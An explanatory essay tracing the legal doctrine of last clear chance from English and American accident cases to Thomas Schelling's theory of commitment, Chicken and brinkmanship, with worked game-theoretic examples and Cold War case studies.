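# Last Clear Chance: Thomas Schelling's Use of a Tort Doctrine in the Strategy of Commitment and Brinkmanship

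## The legal rule: who pays when both parties were careless

In accident law, one party has the last clear chance when it can still prevent an accident and the other party no longer can. Under the rule of that name, a party who had this chance and failed to use it bears the whole loss. The American economist Thomas Schelling borrowed the phrase for the study of conflict, because a party that visibly gives up its own power to stop leaves its opponent with the last chance to avoid disaster.

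The last clear chance rule developed as a way around an older, harsher rule, contributory negligence. Under the older rule, an injured person whose own carelessness helped cause the accident recovers nothing, however careless the other side was. Both rules came from English cases about road accidents, one involving a pole and the other a donkey.

### The pole and the donkey

In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), Butterfield sued over a fall while riding in Derby. Forrester, who was repairing a house by the roadside, had put a pole across part of the road and left another street open for traffic. Butterfield came out of a public house at eight o'clock on an August evening, rode off as fast as his horse could go, struck the pole and fell. A witness said there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards. The jury found for Forrester, and the Court of King's Bench refused Butterfield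 a new trial. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, held that a plaintiff (the person suing) had to show both that the defendant's fault had obstructed the road and that the plaintiff had taken ordinary care to avoid the obstruction. Butterfield had not shown that he took ordinary care, so Forrester paid nothing, even though he had blocked part of the highway.

The donkey's owner, Davies, tied its forefeet together and turned it out to graze on a highway about eight yards wide. Mann's wagon, drawn by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses. It knocked the donkey down and ran over it. The trial judge told the jury that leaving a hobbled animal on the road might well be illegal, but that Davies could still recover damages if the driver could have avoided the accident by ordinary care. The jury awarded him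 forty shillings. Mann's counsel asked for a new trial, arguing from *Butterfield* that neither side can sue when both are at fault.

In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the Court of Exchequer let the verdict stand. Lord Abinger thought it made no difference whether the donkey had any right to be on the road, since the driver could have avoided hitting it by taking proper care. Baron Parke restated the rule that a plaintiff's negligence defeats the claim only if the plaintiff could, by ordinary care, have avoided the consequences of the defendant's negligence. The donkey could not get out of the way, but the driver could still have slowed down. Parke added that otherwise a man might justify driving over goods left on the highway, or over someone asleep there.

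The two decisions are consistent. In each, the party with the later chance to prevent the accident lost the case. In *Last Clear Chance* (1938), the Yale law professor Fleming James argued that *Davies* went no further than this. He found it amusing that later writers had treated the decision as a heresy because they had come to assume that any fault by the plaintiff completely barred recovery. Some English judges had described the law that way in the years between the two cases. One told a jury in 1832 that the defendant must win if the plaintiff's negligence "in any way concurred" in the injury. Where judges applied such a broad bar, *Davies v. Mann* served as an exception, and practically every American jurisdiction adopted it.

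### Three periods

An accident of this kind has three periods. At first either party can prevent it, then only one can, and finally neither can.

Suppose a walker has wandered onto a narrow railway bridge without looking for trains, and needs 20 seconds to get off it. A train is 450 metres away and moving at 15 metres a second, so it will reach her in 30 seconds. With its brakes fully on, the train needs 180 metres to stop.

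| Seconds | Can the walker get clear? | Can the driver stop in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 to 18 | No | Yes |
| 18 to 30 | No | No |

The walker needs 20 seconds to get clear, and second 10 is her last chance to start. The train can still stop in time if the driver brakes by second 18, when it is 180 metres away. A court applying last clear chance looks at the eight seconds between, when only the driver could prevent the accident. If the driver was reading a newspaper and didn't look up until second 20, the railway pays all of the walker's damages, even though she should never have been on the bridge.

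The injured party can also be the only one able to prevent the accident during the middle period. If a heavier train needs 330 metres to stop, the driver must start braking by second 8, but the walker can still save herself until second 10. For those last two seconds, only she can prevent the accident. Like Butterfield, she then recovers nothing, even if the driver should also have been keeping a better lookout.

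Real accidents seldom come with such clear figures. In *Stanley v. The National Fruit Company Limited* (1930), the Supreme Court of Canada quoted Lord Birkenhead's judgment on a collision at sea, in which he wrote that where a court can draw a clear line between two acts of negligence, it should look only to the later one. Sometimes, though, the second act follows so closely on the first, and is so mixed up with the situation the first created, that the later wrongdoer can fairly blame the earlier fault in part. At common law the plaintiff in such a case recovered nothing. The Canadian judges thought the line was clear enough in *Stanley*. A truck following a few feet behind a sedan had hit a man standing still in a street in Saskatoon. Two cars had just passed him safely, so even if he had been careless to stand there, his carelessness would have done no damage without the truck driver's.

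### Helplessness, inattention and knowledge

The walker on the bridge is helpless from second 10 on. Most of the difficulty in the American cases came from people who were only inattentive and could have saved themselves by looking up.

Courts everywhere held a defendant liable to a helpless plaintiff if he saw the danger and could have prevented the accident after he realised, or should have realised, that the plaintiff was helpless. Many courts also held a defendant liable if he had not seen the plaintiff but would have done so by keeping the lookout he owed. The American Law Institute adopted that position in its Restatement of Torts, an influential digest of the case law. James wrote that most jurisdictions agreed, but Irval Mortensen, in *Arizona's Last Clear Chance Doctrine*, a law review comment from the early 1960s, described them as "a strong minority".

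An inattentive plaintiff had to prove more, namely that the defendant actually knew of the plaintiff's situation and had reason to realise that the plaintiff was not paying attention. In *Odekirk v. Austin* (1961), a driver hit a man who was running down a busy street with his back to the traffic. The driver could have seen him but did not, so the Arizona court refused to apply last clear chance. The result would have been the opposite if the driver had seen him and carried on. The main exception was Missouri, whose courts let an inattentive plaintiff recover even from an inattentive defendant under what they called the humanitarian doctrine.

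Letting an inattentive plaintiff recover at all is hard to reconcile with the idea of a last chance. James gives the example of a deaf man who walks towards a streetcar track without looking. The motorman watches him for a long time and sounds the gong, but doesn't realize that the man has not heard it. The car needed 40 feet to stop, while the man could have stopped at once, so his opportunity to avoid the accident lasted longer than the motorman's. Most courts nevertheless let such a plaintiff recover and said that the motorman had the last clear chance. Mortensen fairly objects that the plaintiff's negligence becomes no more remote because the defendant happened to see him. The courts seem to have felt that ignoring a danger one has seen is worse than failing to notice it, and to have expressed this feeling in terms of timing.

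A driver who sees someone in the road may assume that the person will step aside, until something about the situation suggests otherwise. The driver's duty to act on the person's helplessness or inattention begins only then.

### The defendant with bad brakes

A defendant may be unable to prevent an accident at the last moment because of his own much earlier negligence. The leading case is *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach*, decided in 1915 by the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Canada. Lawyers usually date it to 1916, when the report appeared. One of the company's electric cars had killed Benjamin Sands, who had ridden onto a level crossing in a cart without keeping a proper lookout. The motorman braked, but the company had sent the car out with a defective brake, and the car could not stop in time.

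The same thing can happen on the bridge. Suppose the train needs 330 metres to stop only because the railway has let the brakes wear out. The driver sees the walker, reasonably expects her to get clear, and brakes at second 10, as soon as it is plain that she cannot. The train is then 300 metres away, so it hits her. Good brakes would have stopped it with 120 metres to spare. Judged by timing alone, there was no moment when the railway could still have prevented the accident and the walker could not.

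The Privy Council still held the company liable. Its judges pointed out that otherwise a company that supplied a bad brake and a good motorman would be better off than one that supplied a good brake and a careless motorman. James quotes the textbook writer John Salmond's version of the principle, that a defendant who would have had the last opportunity but for his own negligence is treated as having had it. In Salmond's example, a carter is lying drunk at the bottom of his cart when it runs into another vehicle, and he cannot plead that he was in no state to steer. Chief Justice Anglin of Canada, who dissented in *Stanley*, called this kind of fault "disabling negligence". It comes before the plaintiff's carelessness, but its effects continue and cause harm afterwards.

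Most American courts refused to follow *Loach*. They judged the defendant by the speed and equipment he actually had when the crisis arose, and the Restatement likewise referred to his "then existing ability" to avoid the harm. They had a good logical case. If a worn brake counts as a fresh wrong at every moment until the collision, then so should the plaintiff's decision to walk onto the bridge, and no court was willing to treat plaintiffs that way. James accepted this logic but disliked its result. Under the American rule, a streetcar company was liable if its motorman failed to look, but it escaped liability if it had been even more careless and had also neglected the brakes so badly that looking would have been no use.

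### From one loser to two

Judges usually defended last clear chance by arguing that the later wrong was the "proximate cause" of the injury and the earlier one only a condition of it. James and Mortensen both rejected this argument. When the same collision injures a bystander, courts hold both careless parties liable, so they evidently think both caused it. Mortensen concluded that the doctrine was only a way of deciding who pays, and that courts should say so.

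A better defence is that the party with the later opportunity to prevent the accident is usually more to blame. The United States Supreme Court offered that justification in 1927, and it suits the donkey case well. It works less well when the two parties' opportunities are closer in time, and James thought they were very close in the typical case of the 1930s. If a pedestrian lost in thought walked into the path of a car whose motorman was counting fares, a Connecticut court had to establish whether the motorman could still have prevented the collision after the pedestrian crossed the line of the car's overhang. The pedestrian could recover in full if so, but got nothing if the motorman's last chance had come an instant before the crossing, even though the two had been about equally careless.

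Contributory negligence put the whole loss on one careless party, and the basic weakness of last clear chance was that it moved the whole loss to the other. James believed that most people wanted neither result and felt that a victim who was partly to blame should get something, though less than a blameless one. He admitted that he could not prove this, but he thought that juries already decided cases that way, whatever the judge told them. One jury had done so openly in 1839, three years before *Davies v. Mann*, when it awarded a plaintiff half his damages because "there were faults on both sides". The Chief Justice of the Common Pleas let the verdict stand.

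Comparative negligence divides the loss according to each party's share of fault. A plaintiff who lost $100,000 and was 40 per cent to blame would recover nothing under contributory negligence, $100,000 under last clear chance, and $60,000 under comparative negligence.

Britain made the change by statute. Jenny Steele, in *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, traces it to a committee of lawyers who modelled it on the law of collisions at sea, where courts already divided losses between ships. In one of the cases behind the reform, a car struck a girl who had got off a tram in Glasgow and dragged her some 20 yards along the street. The lower court held that her own inattention defeated her claim, and she had to go to the House of Lords to keep her damages. Under the Act, a claimant's fault no longer bars recovery, and the court reduces the damages by whatever amount it thinks "just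 and equitable". Steele finds that the reform eventually ended the search for a single decisive cause, though the reformers did not intend this. She suggests that today the girl would almost certainly settle out of court, with her damages reduced for her inattention.

In the United States the best-known turning point is *Li v. Yellow Cab Company* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across oncoming traffic in Los Angeles, and a speeding taxi hit her car. The trial judge found her negligent and awarded her nothing. On appeal, the Supreme Court of California replaced contributory negligence with a form of comparative negligence in which even a plaintiff who is mostly to blame recovers a share of her damages. The court also abolished last clear chance, because the exception was unnecessary once a plaintiff's carelessness no longer defeated her claim. Most other states also adopted some form of comparative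 negligence, by statute or judicial decision.

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia have kept both contributory negligence and last clear chance. So has the District of Columbia, although since 2016 a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a motor vehicle there can recover unless he or she was more to blame than the other side. In 2013, in *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia*, Maryland's highest court declined to abandon contributory negligence and left any change to the legislature. A volunteer coach had grabbed the crossbar of an unanchored goal, which fell on his face. The jury found both him and the association negligent, so he recovered nothing.

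## How commitment leaves the last chance to the other side

Schelling came to the doctrine through foreign aid. He worked in Europe on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that began in 1948, and then spent three years reviewing aid proposals for the White House. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, finds that aid negotiations influenced Schelling's first essay on commitment more than the struggle with the Soviet Union did. He published that essay, *An Essay on Bargaining*, in 1956, a year before his first summer at the RAND Corporation, where American theorists were working on national security. It already contains the passage on last clear chance, which reappears almost word for word in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

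The essay is about haggling. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept anything above $14,000. Both would prefer any price in between to no sale, and each knows that the other would give way before losing the deal, so neither can make a credible final demand. Schelling imagines that the buyer signs an enforceable contract betting a third person $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. At $17,000 the buyer would now gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse, and the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house. The seller could, however, find the third person and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off. Dutta (2023) describes Schelling's theory as a third approach to bargaining, alongside models in which the two sides take turns making offers and models based on reputation.

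### The argument in four premises

Schelling argues that a bargainer who makes a commitment hands the "last clear chance" to the other party, who has to understand that the outcome now depends on him alone. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and a second driver realises it, the second driver has to yield. Schelling returned to the doctrine in "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He describes the same three periods there as on the railway bridge, and concludes that when both sides abhor a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges things to its liking and leaves the other the last chance to turn aside.

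The argument has four premises:

1. Both sides want to avoid the collision.
2. There is a point of no return, and both sides know where it is.
3. One side visibly cannot stop.
4. The other side still can, and knows it.

If all four hold, the other side yields.

Under the first premise, the other side must dislike the collision more than giving way, or it would have no reason to yield. It need not be the side that would suffer more from the collision. Schelling notes that a threat to smash an old car with a new one may work if the owner of the old car believes it.

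Without a known point of no return, the other side could put off its decision and hope for what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The first side also wants to avoid a collision, so as long as it can stop, its opponent may reasonably hold course and wait for it to do so. The opponent must also know that the first side has lost control, because a commitment he doesn't know about cannot influence him.

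The fourth premise ensures that somebody can still prevent the disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American navy set up a blockade to stop Soviet ships carrying weapons to the island. *The Art of Commitment* points out that if the ships could not have been recalled, the blockade would only have prepared the way for a clash. Moscow could still reach them by radio, so it had the last clear chance to turn them around. Moscow also had to understand its position, because a threat is little use against an opponent who cannot hear it, understand it or control himself.

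### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each must either yield or hold course. If both yield, neither gains or loses. If only one yields, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither yields, they crash and each loses 10. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B yields | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
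| A holds course | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should hold course if A expects B to yield, for a gain of 1, and should yield if A expects B to hold course, for a loss of 1 instead of 10. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver holds course and the other yields, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one more than the other.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that B holds course. If A yields, A loses 1 whenever B holds course, so A's average payoff is −*p*. If A holds course, it is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. A is willing to choose at random only if the two are equal:

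−*p* = 1 − 11*p*, so *p* = 0.1.

The game is symmetrical, so A also holds course with probability 0.1. The drivers crash one time in a hundred, and each loses 0.1 on average.

Now suppose that A can no longer stop or turn, and B can see this. This removes the row of the table in which A yields. B yields because −1 is better than −10. A gains 1, compared with an average loss of 0.1 before, and B loses 1. B would also yield if the payoff from a crash were −100 or −2.

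A person deciding alone seldom gains from having fewer options. A gains here because B's choice depends on what B expects A to do.

A driver can get the same result without losing the power to stop. Schelling suggests in a footnote, not very seriously, that the right of way may belong to the first driver who visibly takes out insurance against every contingency. If insurance raises A's payoff from a crash to 0, A does better by holding course whatever B does. B cannot do the same, because no company will insure B once A has a policy.

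### Ways of giving up the power to stop

The speeding driver relies on momentum, which is harder to use against someone who is standing still. Suppose a parked car blocks the road, and its driver needs eight seconds to start the engine and get clear. An approaching car can stop in five. By the time the approaching driver can no longer stop, it is already too late for the parked driver to get clear, so there is never a moment when only the parked driver can prevent the crash. *The Art of Commitment* uses this problem to explain why deterring people from acting is often easier than "compellence", Schelling's term for making them act.

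When protesters lie down in front of a bulldozer that can stop faster than they can get up and out of the way, there comes a point at which only the operator can prevent bloodshed. The walker on the railway bridge was in the same position between seconds 10 and 18 through carelessness, but the protesters put themselves there on purpose.

Legislators can commit themselves by acting just before a session ends. An American president has to sign or veto a bill as a whole, including any rider, which is a provision attached to an unrelated bill. If Congress adds a rider to a bill the president needs when the session is about to end, it has no time to send a better one. Schelling says this leaves the president the last clear chance to pass the bill.

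An agency can do something similar by deliberately spending its annual budget early in the year. The legislature then has to vote more money or let the agency's work stop. The economist Arthur Smithies called the tactic "coercive deficiency". One remedy is to release the money in instalments.

Soldiers have long used terrain to commit themselves to fight. The Greek commander Xenophon, facing an attack he had not sought, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. They could not run away, so an enemy who advanced could not hope to scatter them. Xenophon also wanted the enemy to think they could retreat easily in every direction. When he had to charge a hill himself, he left its defenders a way out so that they would lose little by yielding.

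In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist government had retreated from mainland China to Formosa (now usually called Taiwan), moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the mainland. Because the troops would have had great difficulty leaving under fire, they would have to fight if the Communists attacked, and the United States would probably have to help them. The move left the Communists to decide whether to attack and, if they did, the United States to decide whether to let Chiang suffer a military disaster. Schelling wrote that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island, but he thought the move shrewd from Chiang's point of view.

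American policy in Europe moved in the same direction. In 1954 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, proposed that the United States reserve the decision on when, where and how to answer aggression. Three years later he argued for stronger local defences, so that an aggressor would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling approves of the change because it left the final decision on all-out war to the Soviet Union.

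Schelling's best-known example is the garrison in West Berlin, a city surrounded by East Germany. The Americans had 7,000 soldiers there, and the Western allies 12,000 in all. They could not have defeated the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". The garrison was a trip wire, because the United States could hardly stay out of the war if Soviet troops overran it. That left the Soviets to decide whether to start a war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, supposedly used the same reasoning in reverse. When reminded that Berlin was not worth a war to him either, he answered that it was the West that would have to cross a frontier.

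A president can still choose not to go to war after a garrison is killed, and the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that such deaths create as much pressure as Schelling supposed. Their paper *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) points out that President Roosevelt did not retaliate when attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans in 1941. American troops eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after suffering casualties. An attacker may also seize territory so fast that the defender must either accept the loss or start a larger war to reverse it, which leaves the defender with the last chance to avoid that war.

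Reiter and Poast add that the archives contain no sign of a Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison did not deter a planned attack. This makes Berlin much weaker evidence for trip wires, though Soviet leaders might have planned differently if the city had been undefended. *The Art of Commitment* already points out that if a deterrent is in place before anyone considers attacking, nobody ever has to decide against an attack. Korea is a more direct test, since a small American force there in 1950 failed to prevent the North's invasion. But the Secretary of State had described an American defence perimeter that left South Korea out, so the North had another reason to expect the United States to stay out.

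### Weakness and bluff

These tactics turn weakness into bargaining strength. When one side can no longer prevent a disaster that both would suffer, the other has to give something up to prevent it. In Schelling's example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Likewise, a government that cannot collect its own taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a more capable one. Weakness helps in these cases only because the householder and the donors want to prevent the harm and can do so.

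If his opponent holds course, a driver who is only pretending that he cannot stop can still yield and lose 1, whereas a driver who really cannot stop will crash and lose 10. Real commitment is more dangerous than bluffing but easier to prove. The house buyer can show the seller a signed contract, and he would have nothing as convincing if he had invented the bet. Schelling advises someone who wants others to believe a claim about his own limits to make the claim true.

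A threat may also rest on reputation alone. The driver can stop, but he expects stopping to hurt him later because people will no longer believe him. *The Art of Commitment* treats this as a separate and more common kind of commitment. In 1955, for example, the United States used a congressional resolution and a treaty to tie its prestige to the defence of Formosa.

Suppose that yielding in Chicken would also damage A's reputation, lowering A's payoff by a further *R*. If B holds course, A gets −1 − *R* by yielding and −10 by holding course, so A will hold course only if *R* is greater than 9. If B knows that A has less than that at stake, B can safely hold course and wait for A to yield.

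Governments can often reduce the loss by interpreting their promises narrowly. The Western powers were clearly committed to their own sectors of Berlin but only ambiguously to the whole city. When the Berlin Wall went up, they chose the reading that did not require force. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, goes further, arguing that states do not tie their hands to make threats more effective, because they want to be able to avoid a disastrous war. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Cases in which a government cannot stop are probably rare, and most of his military examples depend heavily on reputation as well as on some physical obstacle to retreat.

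### Blame afterwards, pressure beforehand

A court considers last clear chance after a collision to decide who pays for it, whereas Schelling's driver uses it beforehand to make the other driver yield. If he succeeds, there is no damage to pay for. Davies also left the last chance to the other side when he tied his donkey's feet together, but he wasn't trying to make wagons slow down.

Many courts applied the doctrine even if the driver had not seen the helpless plaintiff, as long as he should have. But a strategist's commitment gives an opponent a new reason to yield only if the opponent actually sees that the strategist cannot stop. If he doesn't see it, they may both be killed.

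The law and Schelling's strategy differ most in how they treat people who disable themselves. In *Loach*, the company could not escape liability by relying on its own defective brake, whereas Schelling's driver gains an advantage from having no brakes. If he had cut the brake line himself and then crashed, a court that followed *Loach* would treat him as if he could still have stopped. He might get his way until another driver failed to yield, and then be held liable for the crash.

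Schelling borrowed from the legal doctrine the idea of who can act last to prevent harm, but not its account of fault. He did not argue that the side with the last chance deserves to lose, and his theory does not settle whether that side is morally responsible if it refuses to yield and disaster follows.

There is a good case that the driver left with the last chance is responsible for the crash. That driver knew what was coming, was the only one who could prevent it, and would have lost 1 by yielding, compared with a loss of 10 for each driver in the crash. The other driver's recklessness did not justify letting the crash happen. Baron Parke did not accept that a man could justify driving over someone asleep on the highway, and few people would excuse a bulldozer operator who saw a protester lying in front of the machine and drove on.

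The committed driver, however, made himself unable to stop in order to get his own way. If that shifted the blame, people could escape responsibility for a threat by making it irrevocable. Schelling saw that this might appeal to a threatener. He wrote that someone who cuts off an opponent's food may leave him the last clear chance "for moral or public relations purposes" and blame the opponent's stubbornness if he dies. Landlords who want to get rid of tenants can shut off the water instead of throwing them out. The hardship is hardly the tenants' fault just because they could end it by leaving.

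For judging blame between the two parties, the second argument seems stronger when the committed side had no right to what it demanded. A garrison defending a city and an extortionist can both satisfy all four premises, so the premises cannot determine which of them is in the wrong. The side with the last chance may still deserve some blame for refusing an easy way out, but that blame does not reduce what the other side owes to any bystanders the two harm, such as the many people a war over Berlin would have killed.

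## When nobody can be sure who has the last chance

Schelling knew that real disputes seldom meet all four premises of his argument. In *An Essay on Bargaining* he wrote that commitments often become firm in stages, and that each side may learn of the other's only from newspapers, hearsay or behaviour. The threatened side can also commit itself first. A threat made after that is too late to deter and only makes the disaster certain.

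### Two commitments at once

Suppose both drivers in Chicken are thinking of disabling their steering, and each has to decide before seeing what the other has done. If only one commits, he gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both commit, they crash and each loses 10. If neither commits, assume that both yield and get 0.

Let *c* be the probability that the other driver is committing at the same moment. A driver who commits gets (1 − *c*) − 10*c*, or 1 − 11*c*, on average. A driver who waits gets −*c*. Committing is therefore better only if

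1 − 11*c* > −*c*, so *c* < 0.1.

These are the payoffs of Chicken again, with "commit" in place of "hold course" and "wait" in place of "yield". The drivers face the original game one step earlier, with the same two equilibria in which one driver gets his way. It matters little what we assume happens when neither commits. If the drivers then played the original game at random, each would lose 0.1 on average, and the threshold would rise only to about 11 per cent.

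Schelling thought that the fear of a simultaneous commitment would discourage people from committing at all, but it does so only if they judge the danger correctly. Two drivers who each put the chance of this at 5 per cent will both commit and crash.

The political scientist Janice Gross Stein makes a similar point about nuclear crises in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues. She argues that giving up control can succeed if the two sides move in turn, but if both try it at once, both die. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, whose work the roundtable discusses, reply that last clear chance must then matter even more in nuclear crises than they had recognised, because each side is trying to make the other choose next.

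Two sides that have committed to incompatible positions may still have some time before the crash. Both would like to undo the commitments, but each would prefer the other to go first. Schelling suggests helping an opponent reinterpret his earlier promise so that he can concede without embarrassment. This can work if he has staked only his reputation, but not if he has thrown away his steering wheel. The most convincing commitments are therefore also the most dangerous when both sides make them.

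### Commitments that the other side may not see

Suppose B will hold course unless he sees that A cannot stop. By committing, A gains 1 if B notices and loses 10 if he does not. If B notices with probability *v*, A's average payoff is *v* − 10(1 − *v*), or 11*v* − 10. If A yields, he loses 1. Committing is therefore better only if *v* is greater than 9/11, or about 82 per cent.

People under threat can use this by making themselves hard to reach. Schelling observes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. He also suggests a law, which he admits may be impractical, that would immediately confine the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped so that the kidnapper could not ask them for a ransom. Being out of reach helps only if it happens before the other side commits itself.

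*Arms and Influence* includes a much older example, from the *Iliad*. During a chariot race, Antilochus comes up beside Menelaus at a place where floodwater has washed away part of the track. Menelaus shouts at him to hold back. Antilochus drives on as if he hasn't heard, and Menelaus reins in his horses.

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a slight doubt about what the first player has done can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose A moves first and B observes A's move correctly 99 per cent of the time. In an equilibrium where neither player chooses at random, B already knows what A will do, so if he observes something else, he concludes that he is mistaken. His choice therefore doesn't depend on what he sees, and A cannot influence it by moving first. The only possible outcomes of this kind are those that would also be equilibria if both players moved at the same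 time.

In some games this removes the whole advantage of going first. A firm might want to commit to a large output so that its rival produces less. But if the rival no longer adjusts its output to what it observes, the firm would do better to produce less than it had planned, and the rival can work this out.

Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random, so if B's observation of A's move is noisy, either driver may be the one to yield. If both drivers expect A to hold course, B yields whatever he sees. If both expect A to yield, B dismisses any sign that A has committed as a mistake and holds course. A foresees this and yields.

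Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the result depends on excluding random choice. If A occasionally does something unexpected, B has a reason to trust what he sees. They proved that there is always an equilibrium, possibly with some random choice, whose outcome comes close to the one under perfect observation as mistakes in observation become rare. They also proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects this one.

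Their reply is persuasive for most cases of Chicken. B should hold course only if he thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that A is doing so. If a 99 per cent reliable observation shows A holding course, B can still think this only if he was about 99.9 per cent sure beforehand that A would yield. Few people could be that sure about a stranger. But observations in international politics are much less reliable, and a government that has watched a rival back down many times may well ignore a genuine commitment.

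### Chess with a die

In "The Manipulation of Risk", the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling drops the assumption that both sides know where the point of no return is. He imagines a game of chess with an extra outcome called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. Disaster happens as soon as one player's knight and the other player's queen are both across the centre line.

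If White moves a knight across first, Black has the last clear chance to avoid disaster, and he will take it by keeping his queen at home. The rule affects how the two play, but sensible players never bring about the disaster. A losing player can't get a draw by threatening it either, because he would rather resign.

In the second version, disaster is no longer automatic once the knight and queen are both across. Instead, the referee rolls a die, and disaster follows only if it shows a one. Otherwise play continues, and the referee rolls again after each move until somebody retreats. A player might now sensibly move his queen across even though his opponent's knight is already across, in the hope that the opponent will retreat before a one comes up. The chance of disaster is one in six on the first roll and 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52 per cent, over four rolls.

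With the payoffs from Chicken, a player who retreats at once loses 1. If he stays for one roll, and his rival is sure to retreat after it, he gets

(5/6 × 1) + (1/6 × −10) = −0.83.

Staying is slightly better. If the rival would hold out for two rolls, staying would be worth −2.36, and the player should retreat immediately.

A smaller risk makes the tactic much more attractive. Suppose a player plans to stay for one roll and then retreat if his rival has not. If the chance of disaster is one in six, he needs to be at least 90 per cent sure that the rival will give way. If it is one in a hundred, he needs to be only 5 per cent sure. But after 69 rolls at one in a hundred, disaster is more likely than not to have happened.

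Schelling calls this brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster that nobody fully controls in order to make the other side yield. It differs from leaving someone the last clear chance, as with the train driver on the railway bridge, who had until second 18 to brake. In the chess game, both players can still retreat after every safe roll, but because neither knows whether the next roll will be fatal, nobody can identify the last chance to retreat until it has passed.

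Schelling also compares the two sides to climbers chained together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can frighten the other by dancing on loose gravel. He describes the brink as a curved slope on which the climbers might slip, with no sharp edge where one of them could stop and decide. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* later modeled a similar risk in conventional war. In this model, two nuclear powers may be willing to fight over something they both want, even though the fighting could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange.

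Uncertainty about the point of no return can frighten people into stopping, but it can also encourage them to advance in small steps. Hymans and colleagues describe American aid to Ukraine as an advance of this kind. Washington first sent body armour and ammunition, then anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, and later rocket artillery and tanks. Each step was small enough to avoid Russian retaliation. Pauly and McDermott warn that Vladimir Putin may not know in advance where his own red lines are. For such cases, Schelling proposed attaching a small penalty to every step. To stop a man from kicking a dog, for example, one should threaten him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

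### The Cuban missile crisis

At sea, the American blockade of October 1962 left Moscow the last clear chance, but events in the air were more like the game with the die. Pauly and McDermott recount that the confused pilot of an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters that took off in response carried nuclear-tipped missiles because that was standard procedure during an alert. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The Americans had hurriedly set up early-warning radars facing south, and there were several false warnings of a missile attack.

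Neither President Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered any of this. Both could still withdraw, but they could not tell how many more such incidents they would survive.

Pauly and McDermott give the usual brinkmanship explanation of the outcome, which is that Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. Khrushchev did agree on 28 October to remove the missiles, but Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. If Khrushchev alone had been able to prevent a war, Kennedy would have had little reason to offer him anything. A shared danger that grew with every day of delay explains the bargain better.

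### Whether trip wires work

*The Truth About Tripwires* compares cases in which the defender had different numbers of troops on the spot to test whether trip wires deter attacks. The best comparison is between Korea in 1949 and in 1950, because the same leaders considered the same invasion both times.

In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an attack on the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans were left, and American officials were calling the force a trip wire. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him it would be over within days. Stalin said the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

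Reiter and Poast also answer the objection that Stalin was relying on the American Secretary of State's speech about the defence perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen", and Stalin still worried about American intervention after it. He evidently judged the garrison by how much it could slow the invasion, and hoped to win before the United States could send a larger force.

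He was wrong about the American response, since the United States entered the war within days. The commitment was stronger than it looked, but it did not deter him. But Korea is only one pair of decisions, and the number of troops was not the only change between them. The Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China.

The third case, Belgium in 1914, is weaker evidence because Britain had no troops there. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the German plan of attack, wrote in 1912 that a march through Belgium would be very difficult if the English army was present. This suggests that a large British force might have deterred Germany, but nobody can know how Germany would have responded to a small one.

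Reiter and Poast review several surveys that test another part of the argument, that the public will demand action when soldiers die. In an experiment by Michael Tomz, Americans read about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they read that 20 Americans had died in the first fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns got a similar result in Britain with a story about four dead pilots. Both experiments measured disapproval of a leader who failed to carry out a threat, not support for a war. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward asked more directly about attacks on troops stationed abroad, in surveys covering a range of imagined conflicts. The deaths had an effect in only some situations, and it was small.

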